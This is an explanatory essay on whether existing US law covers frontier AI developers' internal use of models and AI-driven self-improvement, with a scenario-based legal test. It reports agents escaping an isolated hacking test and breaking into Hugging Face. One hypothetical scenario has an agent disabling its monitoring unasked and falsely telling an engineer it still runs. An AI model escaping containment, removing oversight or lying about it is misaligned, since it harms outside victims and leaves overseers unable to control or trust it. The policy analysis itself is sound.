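# Whether existing US law covers the internal use and self-improvement of AI, and how to test the claim

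## The claim, and who makes it

Lawyers, economists and policy groups in the United States disagree about whether existing law covers what frontier AI developers do with their models before release. These companies, such as Anthropic, OpenAI and Google, train the most capable general-purpose models. They use their strongest models internally before releasing them to customers, and increasingly use them to build the next ones. Some argue that general laws against fraud and negligence, together with government agencies' existing powers, cover any harm that may result. Critics reply that legislatures and courts developed those laws for products, users and visible injuries, and that a model used inside a laboratory may involve none of these. Existing law here means law in force in December 2026, including the frontier AI laws that several states have passed, but not bills or voluntary commitments.

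### Internal deployment and self-improvement

Internal deployment is the use of an AI model only within the company that developed it, whether by staff or by other AI systems. In *AI Behind Closed Doors*, a report from the AI safety organisation Apollo Research, Stix, Pistillo and colleagues (2025) define it almost identically, and note that an internal system may run with different safeguards and permissions from its public counterpart. In *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026), OpenAI describes it as the second of three stages: the company trains and tests a model in sealed-off computing environments, then employees use it for practical work, and then it is released to outsiders. The Chinese technology site IT之家, summarising that document in *OpenAI 自曝模型失控险情*, reports that employees at the second stage can let a model reach the wider internet, Slack, code repositories and internal infrastructure.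 Few customers would give a model that much access. OpenAI now monitors all internal deployments that use tools, a change it made after its agents broke into the AI platform Hugging Face in July 2026.

The America First Policy Institute, a conservative think tank, estimates that in early 2026 the leading companies' undisclosed models were about two months ahead of the public ones. Part of the lag is routine, because engineers need weeks to prepare a new model for public use while their colleagues already use it.

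Self-improvement means AI systems doing a large part of the research that produces more capable AI systems. It is also called automated AI research or recursive self-improvement, though some writers reserve the last term for the extreme case. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* uses it for a system that can design and develop its own successor with full autonomy, and reports that the company has not reached that point. The broader definition is more useful for a legal question, because a rule limited to the extreme case would miss everything the companies do today.

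AI models already do a good deal of the work of developing AI. Anthropic reports that, as of May 2026, its model Claude wrote more than 80% of the code merged into the company's codebase, up from a low single-digit percentage before February 2025. Its typical engineer was merging eight times as much code per day as in 2024, though the company says this almost certainly overstates the real gain in productivity. A better measure is a test that Anthropic repeats with each release, in which the model must make a small training program run faster. Claude Opus 4 achieved a speedup of about 3 times in May 2025, and Claude Mythos Preview about 52 times in April 2026. A skilled person needs four to eight hours to reach 4 times. Choosing which problems to work on remained a human strength. Hyperdimensional's *On Recursive Self-Improvement (Part II)* quotes a similar statement from OpenAI, which said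 its researchers used early versions of GPT-5.3-Codex to debug that model's own training.

METR, an outside nonprofit that evaluates AI models, spent 11 weeks on Anthropic's internal research and published its assessment on November 5, 2026. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* reports that benchmark scores for Anthropic's models had grown since October 2025 at 1.9 times their earlier rate, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. METR attributed most of the acceleration to AI, particularly to models Anthropic had not released, one of which had finished training in July. Human researchers remained in control and used the models mainly as assistants.

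Dean Ball, a policy writer now employed at OpenAI, reports in Hyperdimensional's *Iron Makes Iron* that sceptics at OpenAI and Google DeepMind criticised the study's rigour, partly because Anthropic had redacted so much, and pointed to the company's fast-growing spending on computing power. METR had considered computing power and was confident that faster growth in training compute did not explain the acceleration. The complaint about redactions is fairer. ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) reproduces a statement in which Anthropic's co-founder Sam McCandlish conceded that they make the work harder to check. But Anthropic had also told prospective shareholders that it might "imminently" meet its own definition of dramatically accelerated progress attributable to AI, and a company has little reason to invent such a disclosure in a stock-market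 filing.

On November 30, 2026, Anthropic's chief executive published *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026), which proposes principles for legislation and announces steps the company will take without waiting for any. After training each model that advances the frontier, Anthropic will wait 14 days before using it for research aimed at improving the capabilities of future models. Staff may use the model for other work in the meantime. The announcement describes the wait as an experiment and a "first small step". *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier* (Häggström, 2026) quotes the announcement and attacks the measure as hopelessly inadequate.

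Amodei has proposed a much longer legal minimum of 60 to 90 days, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI*. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, estimates the difference using a forecasting model from the research group AI Futures Project. A 14-day wait, kept up throughout the period of rapid progress, would delay the full automation of AI research by a median of about two weeks, and the longer wait would delay it by about two months. Both estimates are very uncertain. Anthropic chose the 14-day wait for itself and can change it, and the promise does not bind competitors.

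### Where US law comes from

A rule that binds an American company may come from a legislature, judges or an agency. Statutes are the laws that Congress and the state legislatures pass. A federal court cannot convict a company for conduct, however reckless, unless Congress has passed a statute that makes the conduct a crime.

Tort law is the law of civil wrongs, and judges have built most of it case by case. A person who has been harmed sues, and if the court finds the defendant responsible, it orders the defendant to pay. In the most common kind of claim, negligence, the injured person must show that the defendant owed a duty of care, fell short of it, and so caused the harm. Each decision guides later ones, which is how tort law, which began long before electricity, came to cover cars and household appliances without anyone drafting a code for them.

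Federal agencies such as the Federal Trade Commission and the Department of Commerce can investigate companies, write binding rules or forbid transactions, but only as far as a statute allows. Whether an agency can act against a risk from AI therefore depends on the wording of a law that Congress may have passed decades earlier for another purpose.

Federal law applies across the country and prevails over state law where the two conflict. Congress can also bar the states from regulating a subject at all, which lawyers call preemption. Where it has not done so, states may pass their own laws, and most tort law is state law. A developer in San Francisco is therefore subject to federal law, California statutes and the decisions of California judges, and possibly to the courts of another state if it causes harm there.

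Much of the argument about AI concerns whether the law applies before or after someone is harmed. Before-harm law works through permits, mandatory precautions and duties to report, while after-harm law works through damages and most prosecutions. Economists call the two *ex ante* and *ex post*. They overlap somewhat, because a company that expects to pay for an accident has a reason to prevent it, and a judge can sometimes order a defendant to stop before the damage is done.

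### The case for existing law

*AI Regulation and the Case for a Federal Moratorium*, from the International Center for Law & Economics, states the claim most plainly. The centre, a think tank that applies economic analysis to regulation, wants Congress to suspend new state laws aimed specifically at AI, and it denies that this would leave a legal vacuum. It argues that law should be neutral between technologies and address harmful outcomes whatever tool caused them. In its view, negligence and product liability cover physical and economic damage, and consumer-protection statutes cover false claims about what a system can do. It adds that fraud is illegal with or without AI, and that civil-rights law applies to a biased hiring decision whether a manager or an algorithm made it. The centre sees the remaining problem as one of enforcement.

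A principle about outcomes is attractive for a technology that changes every few months. "AI" is a loose category of computing methods, and legal definitions of it will tend to cover harmless uses and miss dangerous ones. The International Center for Law & Economics adds that complying with regulation is largely a fixed expense, so it burdens small firms most. It cites a study in which regulatory burdens acted like a 2.5% tax on profits and cut total innovation by 5.4%. Its historical precedent is the Commercial Space Launch Amendments Act of 2004, in which Congress postponed new rules to protect the people on board while private spaceflight developed. The Federal Aviation Administration still licensed launches to protect everyone else, so the precedent is less helpful for frontier AI, where most worries are about harm to the wider public.

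The legal scholar Dickinson makes a deeper argument for the same position in *Law Proofing the Future* (2026), an article in a Harvard law journal. Legislators who regulate a new technology early must guess where it is going, and they lack the scattered, fast-changing knowledge needed to guess well. They also hear most from the largest companies, which stand to gain from rules that burden their rivals. Once a bad rule is in place, it tends to stay because the procedures for changing it are so cumbersome. A court, by contrast, waits for an actual dispute with facts in evidence, applies a general principle such as reasonable care, and leaves later courts to refine the result. Dickinson concludes that the general tools of the common law, which judges make through their decisions, are ready for technologies that nobody has yet imagined.

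Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute, a free-market think tank, belongs to the same school. Dickinson cites his 2014 book *Permissionless Innovation* for the point that policy driven by hypothetical worst cases makes innovation less likely. Thierer has recently criticized the federal government's unpublished arrangements for vetting frontier models, which he called a "behind-closed-doors de facto licensing regime" in Fortune's *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private* (2026). He objects there to arbitrary power, and that objection would hold even if existing law had gaps.

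The claim's main strength for internal use is its generality, since the reasoning isn't limited to products on the market. If a company's AI agents damage another firm's computers, that firm can start from the same principle of reasonable care whether or not the model ever went on sale. A rule written for "released" or "deployed" AI might not cover that case.

In nearly all of the examples, though, someone outside the company uses the technology or is affected by it. The International Center for Law & Economics writes about fraud, misleading advertising and discrimination in hiring and housing. Dickinson discusses the printing press, the elevator, deepfakes, social media and ChatGPT's invented answers. An injured outsider can notice the harm, find a lawyer and go to court. A model that spends three months improving its successor inside a company has no customers and may injure nobody during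 that time. The common-law method depends on disputes, and it is not obvious how the first one about this kind of internal use would arise.

The centre also limits its argument, writing that truly novel problems on the scale of existential risk are matters for Congress rather than for a patchwork of state laws. That is an argument about which legislature should act, and it does not support the idea that tort law and consumer protection already deal with such risks.

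Others have made the claim about the largest risks from frontier AI, but in a much less developed form than the claim about chatbots and hiring software. In September 2026, after Amodei first called for a slowdown, the ChinaTalk podcast's *ModelTalk* discussed a retort from the technology investor David Sacks under the heading of "whether product liability does the job".

### The case against

Americans for Responsible Innovation, a Washington nonprofit that campaigns for AI regulation, makes the most direct denial in *The Path for Federal Frontier AI Governance*. It writes that no existing law requires a developer's safety practices to adequately address the risks of frontier development. It makes this claim immediately after acknowledging the frontier AI laws of California, New York and Illinois. As evidence, it reports that over two years each of the three leading developers walked back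 or worked around its own safety commitments, and that no outside standard prevented this.

LawAI, the Institute for Law & AI, sees the main gap as a lack of information. Mackenzie Arnold, who directs its work on US law, argued after the summer's containment failures that voluntary reports from the companies had proven insufficient. He asked for mandatory incident reporting, powers to investigate and greater visibility into internal deployments. Defenders of the common law will find this harder to answer than a demand for technical standards. Dickinson objects that legislators cannot predict technology well enough to write good rules for it, but a duty to report failures requires far less prediction. Courts also work better when injured people can find out what injured them.

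Concern about internal use also crosses party lines. The America First Policy Institute calls undisclosed models an important loophole in AI and national-security policy.

Scholars who have read the legal texts closely disagree about how large the loophole is. Kwon and Casper (2026), in *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation*, examined how American and European frontier rules in 2025 treated internal systems. They found gaps that could let those systems escape the oversight lawmakers intended, including ambiguity about whether the rules apply to them. A year earlier, Stix and colleagues had reached a more hopeful conclusion. They reviewed more than 20 legal texts and found that in most of them the word "deploy" could extend beyond public or commercial release, and that a few definitions explicitly included internal use. Their sample mixed laws in force with proposals, and American texts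 with European ones, so it shows how drafters can use the word more than what US law now requires. The two findings are compatible, because a company's lawyers can still contest a definition that could include internal use.

Amodei's position does not fully support either camp. In a passage that the blogger thezvi quotes and endorses in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, he wants existing tort liability left at full strength, so that a company that fails to take reasonable care pays for the result and cannot use compliance with an AI statute as a defence. But he rejects the view that liability alone can ensure safety, and Lifland quotes him proposing that government should be able to block internal training and deployment that pose an unacceptable risk to the public. His support for such a power carries some weight because he runs one of the companies it would restrain. However,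 a leading company can also profit from rules that its smaller rivals would struggle to meet, so Dickinson's warning about incumbents applies here too.

### Three versions of the claim

People who say that existing law covers AI may mean that some law applies, that enough law applies, or that no new law is needed. They often use evidence for one of these claims to support another.

The modest version of the claim is that some law applies, and hardly anyone denies it. Frontier developers have to obey criminal law like everyone else. *Risk Reporting for Developers' Internal AI Model Use*, a guide from the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), explains that state frontier laws already require plans and reports on the risks of internal use. Even Americans for Responsible Innovation insists that a federal statute must leave state common-law claims intact, which would be pointless if those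 claims had no value.

The dispute is mainly over whether enough law applies. No single statute or precedent can settle that, because the answer depends on the risk and on what the law is meant to achieve. A right to damages may be enough for a corrupted database that its owner can restore, but it does much less about a danger that nobody outside the company knows of, or a harm too large for any company to pay for. The International Center for Law & Economics makes a respectable case that existing law is enough for familiar harms, but that case has yet to be made for internal deployment and self-improvement.

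Whether new law is needed is a policy question that depends partly on the burdens and quality of whatever legislators would pass. Dickinson, who describes his article as a defence of doing less, comes closest to a general claim that no new law is needed. But a person can also oppose new law while conceding that existing law is thin. In February 2026 Ball wrote in Hyperdimensional that there were no safety or security standards for frontier models and no specific legal constraints on what laboratories may do with the systems that self-improvement produces. He still opposed imposing such standards at that time because he doubted that policymakers could design them well. On this reasoning, a gap in the law doesn't justify new law until there is a workable rule to adopt. By November, in Hyperdimensional, he supported laws to keep humans in practical control of AI development, but still objected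 to policies that treat every use of AI to improve AI as a danger.

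## How to test whether a law covers a risk

Whether enough law applies depends on the risk, so a useful test starts from a particular course of events and not from "AI" in general. It then applies each body of law to the same events. Lawyers do much the same thing when a client brings them a problem. The procedure has eight steps:

1. Fix the facts of the scenario in writing.
2. List the laws that might apply.
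3. Break each law into its elements: whom it binds, what act it concerns, what mental state it requires, what harm, and where.
4. Match the facts to the elements one at a time.
5. Answer five questions about what the law would do.
6. Grade each answer clear, arguable or none.
7. Check who can enforce the law, with what information and how fast.
8. Change one fact and repeat.

The five questions and three grades were devised for this purpose, and no court or agency uses them. The rest is ordinary legal method, and American officials applied much of it fifty years ago to another technology that began in laboratories. In the early 1970s biologists learned to cut DNA and recombine it into new molecules. Some of them worried about accidents, partly because the experiments used *E. coli*, a bacterium that lives in the human gut. In 1976 the National Institutes of Health (NIH) issued safety guidelines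 that applied only to research it funded. A committee of federal agencies began meeting that November to consider how to extend the guidelines to everyone else, including private companies. It asked government lawyers to check whether the government could do this under existing statutes.

### Facts and candidate laws

A written scenario should state who did what, what the company knew and when, who was hurt, and in which state it happened. The analyst will later fill in any missing fact, usually in a way that supports what they already believe.

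The typical error at this stage is to pick only scenarios that suit the conclusion. A defender of existing law will tend to choose an AI agent that damages another firm's computers, since the law has dealt with damaged property for centuries, while a critic will tend to choose a research project that injures nobody. A set of scenarios shows this error if every scenario has the same kind of victim or if none has a victim.

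Dramatic events can distort the choice of scenarios even when nobody intends it. In *Artificial Intelligence and Legal Disruption*, Liu, Maas and colleagues warn that case-by-case legal work tends to follow hype and vivid incidents rather than the seriousness of the problem. Their example is deepfakes, realistic fake videos made with AI. The first deepfake laws, in 2019, dealt with conspicuous uses such as pornography and election videos, and critics called them narrow and full of loopholes. The best protection is to choose the scenarios before reading the statutes, and to include some in which nothing newsworthy happens.

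The list of candidate laws should be broad, because checking an irrelevant law takes little time and overlooking a relevant one can change the result. But it should include only laws in force. *Mapping AI Policy*, a guide for policymakers (Curl and Rozenshtein, 2026), reports that state legislators introduced more than 1,200 AI bills in 2025 and enacted almost 150. Roughly seven in eight of those bills therefore had no legal effect.

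People also make the opposite mistake of treating a bill as proof of a gap in existing law. A bill may be proposed even when existing law could cover the problem, as the recombinant DNA debate shows. By early 1978 a bill was ready that would have extended the NIH's safety rules to private laboratories. Zimmerman, in *The Recombinant DNA Act*, a memo written for the House subcommittee behind the bill, reported that the administration had also spent two months reviewing a way to do this without legislation. Section 361 of the Public Health Service Act let the health secretary make rules against the spread of communicable disease, and Zimmerman wrote that using it "would work legally". Many people still wanted a bill because they feared that such a broad use of section 361 would set a precedent for regulating other activities. A sign of this mistake is that an argument for a gap cites the bill's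 sponsors or preamble instead of the wording of the existing law.

### Matching elements: a laboratory leak

Most legal rules consist of elements, and a rule applies only if the facts satisfy all of them, so a rule with five elements does not apply to facts that satisfy only four.

Suppose that in 1977 modified bacteria leak inside a private company's laboratory and contaminate a technician. The Occupational Safety and Health Act is an obvious law to check, because it requires employers to keep workplaces free of certain dangers. *Recombinant DNA Research* (1977), an article in the Environmental Law Reporter, identified several reasons the Act might not apply.

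| Element | What the Act required | The leak |
|---|---|---|
| Who | An employer, but not a state or its subdivisions | Satisfied by a private company |
| Act | Failing to keep the workplace free of a "recognized hazard" | Doubtful, because the danger was still hypothetical |
| Mental state | No intent to harm | Nothing further to prove |
| Harm | Serious danger to employees | Satisfied only if the bacteria are dangerous |
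| Where | A workplace in the United States | Satisfied |

The case depends mainly on whether a danger that scientists suspect but have not demonstrated counts as "recognized". If the laboratory belongs to a state university, the case fails on the first element, however strong the other elements are. The Act protects only employees, so it would not compensate a neighbour who fell ill.

Other statutes fell short for different reasons. *Recombinant DNA Research* notes that the Toxic Substances Control Act exempted substances made for "scientific experimentation or analysis", and that the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) could act only after finding an unreasonable risk. Section 361 required the health department to conclude that the products of the research might cause human disease, a conclusion the article called arguable. Legislators wrote these laws with workplaces, chemicals and epidemics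 in mind, and each law set a requirement that a speculative danger inside a laboratory might not meet.

Mental state, which lawyers call *mens rea*, causes the most trouble in criminal law. Statutes commonly distinguish a person who means to bring about a result, one who knows it will happen, one who consciously ignores a serious risk of it (recklessness), and one who is merely careless. A crime of intentionally releasing a pathogen would not cover a laboratory manager who knew that a seal was worn and kept working anyway, though a different statute may punish that conduct.

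Analysts can easily treat recklessness as enough when a statute requires intent, because the most natural accusation against an AI company is that it knew of a risk and carried on. A reader can catch this error by comparing the mental state the analysis describes with the one the statute requires. If the analysis calls the company "reckless" and the statute says "intentionally", the analyst still has to show intent. Courts look for the mental state of a person or a company, so saying that an AI agent "wanted" to get into a computer does not establish it.

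### The five questions

Once the elements match, it remains to ask what the law would actually do. "Covered" can mean several things, so the test divides it into five questions:

1. Does the law forbid the conduct? It does if the company broke a rule by acting as it did.
2. Does it require precautions beforehand? Examples are a licence, a containment standard or a safety plan that the company must follow.
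3. Does it inform an authority? This takes a duty to report, or a power to inspect that officials would have some reason to use.
4. Does it let an authority stop the conduct in time? "In time" means before the harm occurs, or before a step that nobody can reverse.
5. Does it make the company pay for harm? Someone must be entitled to claim, and be able to show that the company caused the loss.

The answers often differ for the same law. Under negligence law, a company may have to pay after an accident even though no official learned beforehand that the accident was likely. A reporting statute may get information to an agency that has no power to intervene. A criminal statute can forbid an act without requiring any precaution against doing it by mistake. A verdict of "covered" or "not covered" hides these differences. Much of the disagreement between defenders and critics of existing law arises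 because they are answering different questions.

The questions draw on several sources. The distinction between law that applies before harm and law that applies after it is standard, and Curl and Rozenshtein put it first among seven factors that should shape any rule about AI. They also list the feasibility of enforcement, and separate the certainty of a penalty from its severity. The question about informing an authority comes from critics of internal deployment, who see secrecy as the main problem. Finally, LawAI sorted federal powers in a memo by whether they could help the government track AI development or license it. Tracking corresponds roughly to informing an authority, and licensing combines required precautions with a power to stop the activity.

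Some risks don't need five favourable answers. The test describes what the law does, and readers still have to decide how much they want the law to do.

### Clear, arguable and none

An answer is "clear" when the text of a law or a court ruling establishes that the law applies. It is "arguable" when there is a serious argument that the law applies but no court has accepted it. It is "none" when there is no plausible argument that the law applies, including when the text expressly excludes the case.

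Section 361 was arguable on this scale. Lawyers could explain how it might cover recombinant DNA, and Zimmerman thought the explanation was sound. But the health department never issued the rules, so no judge had to decide. An agency's view of its powers deserves some weight, but it cannot make an answer clear. Since a 2024 Supreme Court decision, federal judges no longer have to defer to an agency's reading of an ambiguous statute.

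"Arguable" covers both arguments that most lawyers would expect to win and arguments that are merely respectable. Finer grades or percentages would be falsely precise, because no court has heard these questions. It is more useful to record the legal element on which the argument depends. For example, "Arguable, if a suspected danger counts as a recognised hazard" identifies what a court would have to decide and what a legislature could change with a few words.

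A higher court can reverse a California appeals court's decision, and the decision does not bind judges in Texas, so an answer can be clear in one state and arguable in another. The usual error in grading is to mark an answer "clear" because the argument for it is good. A "clear" grade with no quoted text or ruling beside it is a sign of this error.

### Who would enforce it, and who would know

A law may satisfy every element and still have little effect if no one enforces it. Each answer should therefore include who would enforce the law, such as a federal prosecutor, a state attorney general, an agency or an injured person with a lawyer. If the analyst cannot name an enforcer, they have probably counted a legal power that no one would use as coverage.

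In 1989 the Administrative Conference of the United States (ACUS), a federal body that studies how agencies work, recommended a survey of biotechnology regulation. For every unregulated area, the survey would record whether an agency had chosen not to use its authority or had none. This matters because an agency can decide to use existing authority after an election or an accident, but only Congress can grant new authority. Long disuse of a power is also a warning sign. One of the strongest powers in the LawAI memo, which lets the president allocate materials and facilities for national defence, had not been used since the end of the Cold War.

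Enforcers also need information, and internal deployment gives them very little. Kwon and Casper point out that when a company releases a model, users complain, researchers test it, journalists write about it and competitors examine it. A model used only inside the company gets none of this outside scrutiny. They contrast AI with industries where officials learn of risks before anything reaches the public. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission keeps inspectors at nuclear plants with immediate access to monitoring data, and drug companies must give the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) their trial plans and results before and during testing.

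Kwon and Casper also describe a circular problem, in which regulators need information to know where to use their powers but can get it only by using them. Their example is a federal bill that would let officials demand a company's code, data and model weights (the learned numbers that make up a model), but officials would first have to know which company to ask. Many existing powers have the same weakness. A subpoena, for example, is a strong tool only against a company that is already under suspicion.

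Ignoring whether anyone would know of the event is perhaps the easiest of these errors to make, because the person writing the scenario knows everything that happened. The sign is an analysis that begins with "the agency could investigate" and never explains what would prompt it to. The writer can fix this by noting which outsider would first learn of the event, how, and on what day.

The day matters because legal and technical processes run at different speeds. If an AI system finishes a piece of research in three weeks, a quarterly report may arrive after the work is done. In an emergency, a court can issue an injunction, an order to stop, within days, but only if someone with the right to sue already has evidence. An analysis of whether an authority could stop the conduct in time should therefore compare how long the legal process takes with how long the technical work takes.

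### Changing one fact

The last step is to change one fact and run the test again. This shows whether coverage depends on that fact and protects against drawing a broad conclusion from one unrepresentative scenario.

Under US biotechnology policy in 1986, a contained experiment, meaning one that released nothing into the environment, could face binding rules or voluntary review depending on who funded it, even if the organism, the building and the danger were the same. The Office of Science and Technology Policy's *Coordinated Framework for Regulation of Biotechnology* (1986) set out which federal agency was responsible for which kind of experiment. For contained research, a federally funded laboratory had to follow its funding agency's rules, and some experiments needed the agency's approval. Privately funded research was generally subject only to voluntary review by the NIH or the Department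 of Agriculture, although certain plant pests and animal pathogens still required a permit.

With AI, the most informative facts to change are probably whether anyone outside the company is hurt, whether the company knew, and whether it said anything false in public. Changing several facts at once is a mistake. If an analyst adds both an injured outsider and a misleading press release to a scenario, and the law then applies, nobody can tell which addition made it apply.

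Repeating the test also helps account for changes in internal AI. Kwon and Casper observe that companies can change internal systems continuously because no customer depends on a stable version. A model that only suggested code in March may be starting its own training runs in June, so an answer that was right in March may no longer be right.

### What earlier surveys could and could not show

In *Summary Statement* (1977), testimony to a Senate subcommittee, NIH director Donald Fredrickson said that government lawyers had considered in detail whether four statutes covered recombinant DNA: the three already described and the Hazardous Materials Transportation Act. The lawyers concluded that none of them, alone or combined, would clearly cover all research and other uses of the technique. The committee accepted this and asked for new legislation. Fredrickson added that any new law should cover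 the "production or use" of recombinant DNA, because the border between research and pilot production was so hard to find. A research exemption is similarly hard to apply to internal AI, since a model that helps to build its successor is both a subject of research and a working tool.

Congress passed none of the bills, and nine years later the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy reached nearly the opposite conclusion, writing that existing statutes "seem adequate" for modern biotechnology. It argued that relying on them would offer protection sooner than new legislation could, and that no single statute would suit products as different as drugs, foods and pesticides. It also admitted that certain microbial products needed additional requirements, which agencies could impose under their existing powers.

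The two reviews reached different conclusions partly because they applied different standards. The lawyers in 1977 asked whether the law would clearly cover everything. The working group behind the 1986 policy started from the laws on products made by traditional genetic methods and asked whether those laws would meet regulatory needs "for the most part". Opinion about the danger had also changed by then, and the NIH had relaxed its guidelines many times. According to the Pew Initiative on Food and Biotechnology's *Guide to U.S. Regulation of Genetically Modified Food and Agricultural Biotechnology Products*, the 1986 policy was based on the assumption that the process of biotechnology posed no unique or special risks. That assumption makes it sensible to look for protection in laws about finished products, but those laws are a poor place to look if the process itself is dangerous.

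Fogleman (1987) objected in *Regulating Science* that the laws in the framework were designed for the end products of technology, not for scientific research. Critics now make a similar objection about AI. The precedent therefore supports defenders of existing law less than it first appears to. It shows that a government can assemble a working system for products out of old statutes, but for contained, privately funded research, the nearest equivalent to internal deployment, the system relied largely on goodwill.

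The framework depended heavily on whether an organism was released into the environment, but the Office of Science and Technology Policy acknowledged that agencies would use somewhat different definitions of release for the time being. The claim that the law is adequate can be correct in general and still leave a company unsure whether a particular greenhouse experiment counts as a release. Comparing the facts of that experiment with the elements of each law would have shown this uncertainty immediately.

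In 2017, the government adopted something closer to a scenario test. The EPA's *Update to the Coordinated Framework for the Regulation of Biotechnology* (2017) describes the revision as the first comprehensive summary of the agencies' roles in 30 years, with case studies showing how the developer of a hypothetical product might navigate the rules. These cases improve on general assertion because a reader can follow each step and dispute it. But they follow a developer who wants to know which agency to approach. They can show where responsibilities overlap, but they are much less likely to identify an activity that no agency is responsible for, or a company that prefers not to contact an agency.

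In *2017 Coordinated Framework for the Regulation of Biotechnology Released* (2017), the Center for Food Safety complained that the update to the framework only clarified existing responsibilities and did not seriously assess deficiencies. The group campaigns for stricter rules, but its criticism describes the update's method fairly. The National Academies' *Preparing for Future Products of Biotechnology* (2017), a more searching review, identified some of the gaps and redundancies that could arise when agencies apply old statutes to new products, but treated proposing amendments as outside its scope. Separating the search for gaps from the proposal of amendments is worth copying, because an analyst who already has a bill in mind has a reason to find the gap it would fill.

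For AI, the most systematic federal survey is LawAI's *Existing Authorities for Oversight of Frontier AI Models*, the 2024 memo mentioned above. It examines whether the government could, without new legislation, track and license advanced chips and the creation and spread of frontier models. Its eleven sections cover the available powers from most to least promising, and describe which of these functions each power could serve and how likely the government is to use it. The memo expresses likelihoods in phrases such as "reasonably likely" because percentages would have suggested false confidence. The list is deliberately overinclusive, and some of the powers on it would face serious legal challenges.

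LawAI's short answer is "no", but the question it answers is a demanding one. A country can lack the powers for a complete licensing system and still have a law that deals with one particular accident. The ranking also cannot be converted into the three grades, because LawAI declined to estimate whether each use would survive in court. It reasonably said that the outcome would depend on how the government went about it. A power may therefore rank near the top because officials would probably try it, even if the legal argument for it is no better than arguable. The memo is most useful for compiling the list of candidate laws and checking who might enforce them.

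Stix and colleagues worked in the other direction, starting with the wording of each legal text and asking whether it could cover internal deployment "under specific interpretations". This is a good way to find arguments that a casual reader would miss, but it examines only part of each law. Even if "deploy" can include internal use, the analyst still has to establish whether the company is large enough for the law to apply, what the law requires of it, and whether anyone would check that it complies.

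A separate chapter by Stix and colleagues reviews how other industries handle dangerous things before they reach the market, focusing mostly on biological agents, new chemicals and new pesticides. They found recurring features such as risk evaluations, limits on internal access, and disclosure of safety information to selected outsiders. Such a comparison can show that regulating internal work is possible and fairly common, but not that any existing law does so for AI.

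### Checking the result

Much of the test depends on judgement, so an analyst with a firm view of AI regulation could steer it towards almost any result without writing anything false. Three checks make this harder.

For the most important answers, two lawyers can write opposing briefs on whether the law applies. Each must make the best case possible from statutory text and decided cases. If the lawyer arguing that the law applies can cite nothing that fits the facts, the grade is "none". If the lawyer arguing that it does not apply has only policy complaints, the grade may well be "clear". If both have something to cite, the grade is "arguable", and comparing the briefs will usually show which element of the law is in dispute.

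Two people should also grade the answers separately before they compare notes. Five scenarios and five questions produce 25 answers for each body of law, which is enough to see a pattern in the disagreements. The simple rate of agreement can mislead because graders sometimes agree by chance. Suppose each grader marks 60% of answers arguable, 20% clear and 20% none. If they chose at random in those proportions, they would still agree 44% of the time (0.6² + 0.2² + 0.2² = 0.44). Cohen's kappa corrects for this by dividing the agreement beyond chance by the maximum possible agreement beyond chance. If the two graders agreed on 70% of the answers, kappa would be (0.70 − 0.44) / (1 − 0.44), or about 0.46, which is only moderate. The graders should then publish the disputed answers as disputed instead of compromising on a grade.

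Finally, every answer needs a date, because the law changes. LawAI's memo ranked the Defense Production Act first among its authorities, partly because the government was already using it to collect safety information from AI developers. That programme rested on an executive order, which President Trump revoked in January 2025. According to the memo, Congress had last renewed the act until September 2025. Anyone who repeated the ranking after that without checking both points would have been describing the law as it stood in 2024.

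## The scenarios, and the real incidents behind them

All five scenarios concern the same imaginary company, a frontier developer with its offices and computers in California. It meets every size threshold in the state laws on frontier AI. Its shares do not trade publicly, and everyone with access to its unreleased models is a US citizen.

METR wants independent investigators of real incidents to establish which models took part, under what conditions, and which safeguards were active, according to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident METR urges independent root cause investigations*. The scenarios specify these facts, along with what employees knew, who suffered a loss and what the company told the public.

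1. Break-out. Staff test how well an unreleased model can hack, in a computing environment that should have no internet access. They have turned off the safeguards that customers' versions have, in order to measure the model's full ability. Nobody at the company has seen agents get past the limits of a test before. The agents get out, enter the servers of a software firm in New York without permission and copy private data. No employee ordered this or knew of it at the time. The firm spends $400,000 on investigation and repairs. The company discovers its role a week later, tells the firm, and announces the incident the next day.
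2. Disabled monitoring. Engineers use agents for ordinary programming inside the company. While moving a program to a new system, an agent removes the software that monitors agents' behaviour, although nobody asked it to. When an engineer asks, the agent replies falsely that the monitoring is still running. Staff discover the truth nine hours later and restore it. They find no sign of harm to anyone outside, and the company says nothing publicly.
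3. Quiet self-improvement. For three months, thousands of agents running the company's best unreleased model design, run and interpret most of the experiments behind its successor. Staff choose the overall goals and read summaries, but they do not read most of the code. Internal tests show that capability has risen as much in those three months as in the previous year, and senior managers know this. Containment and monitoring work as intended, nobody suffers any harm, and the company makes no public statement about the research.
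4. Concealed capability. Testers find that an unreleased model could carry out a serious cyberattack on a water utility with little human help. They report this in writing to the chief executive, and staff go on using the model internally. In version A, the company says nothing publicly. In version B, it publishes a statement that its testing has found the model safe. Nobody misuses the model.
5. Stolen model. Outsiders use a contractor's password to copy the weights of an unreleased model. Nobody had warned the company that its security was weak. It notices the theft ten days later, does not know who the thieves are or what they have done with the copy, and has told nobody outside the company.

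### Why these five

The scenarios range from visible harm to none, though not in numerical order. In the break-out, an outside victim can show a court its financial losses. In the theft, the first victim is the company, and any danger to other people comes later. Disabled monitoring involves an identifiable failure but no injured outsider. Concealed capability involves a known danger and, in version B, a false statement, but no failure. Quiet self-improvement involves no victim, failure or false statement.

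This range of scenarios separates laws that require a victim from laws that do not. A right to damages may work well for the New York firm but do nothing about three months of unreported research. A law against deception may treat the two versions of scenario 4 differently even though the model is equally dangerous in both.

### The Hugging Face break-in

Scenario 1 is a simplified version of what happened in July 2026 to Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models and datasets. OpenAI was testing how well two models could hack. One was GPT-5.6 Sol, which customers could already use in a version with more safeguards. The other, which did most of the damage, was a research model that only a small number of employees used and that OpenAI did not intend to release. According to OpenAI's *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* (2026), the company ran the tests in isolated environments and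 disabled certain safeguards to measure the models' full hacking ability.

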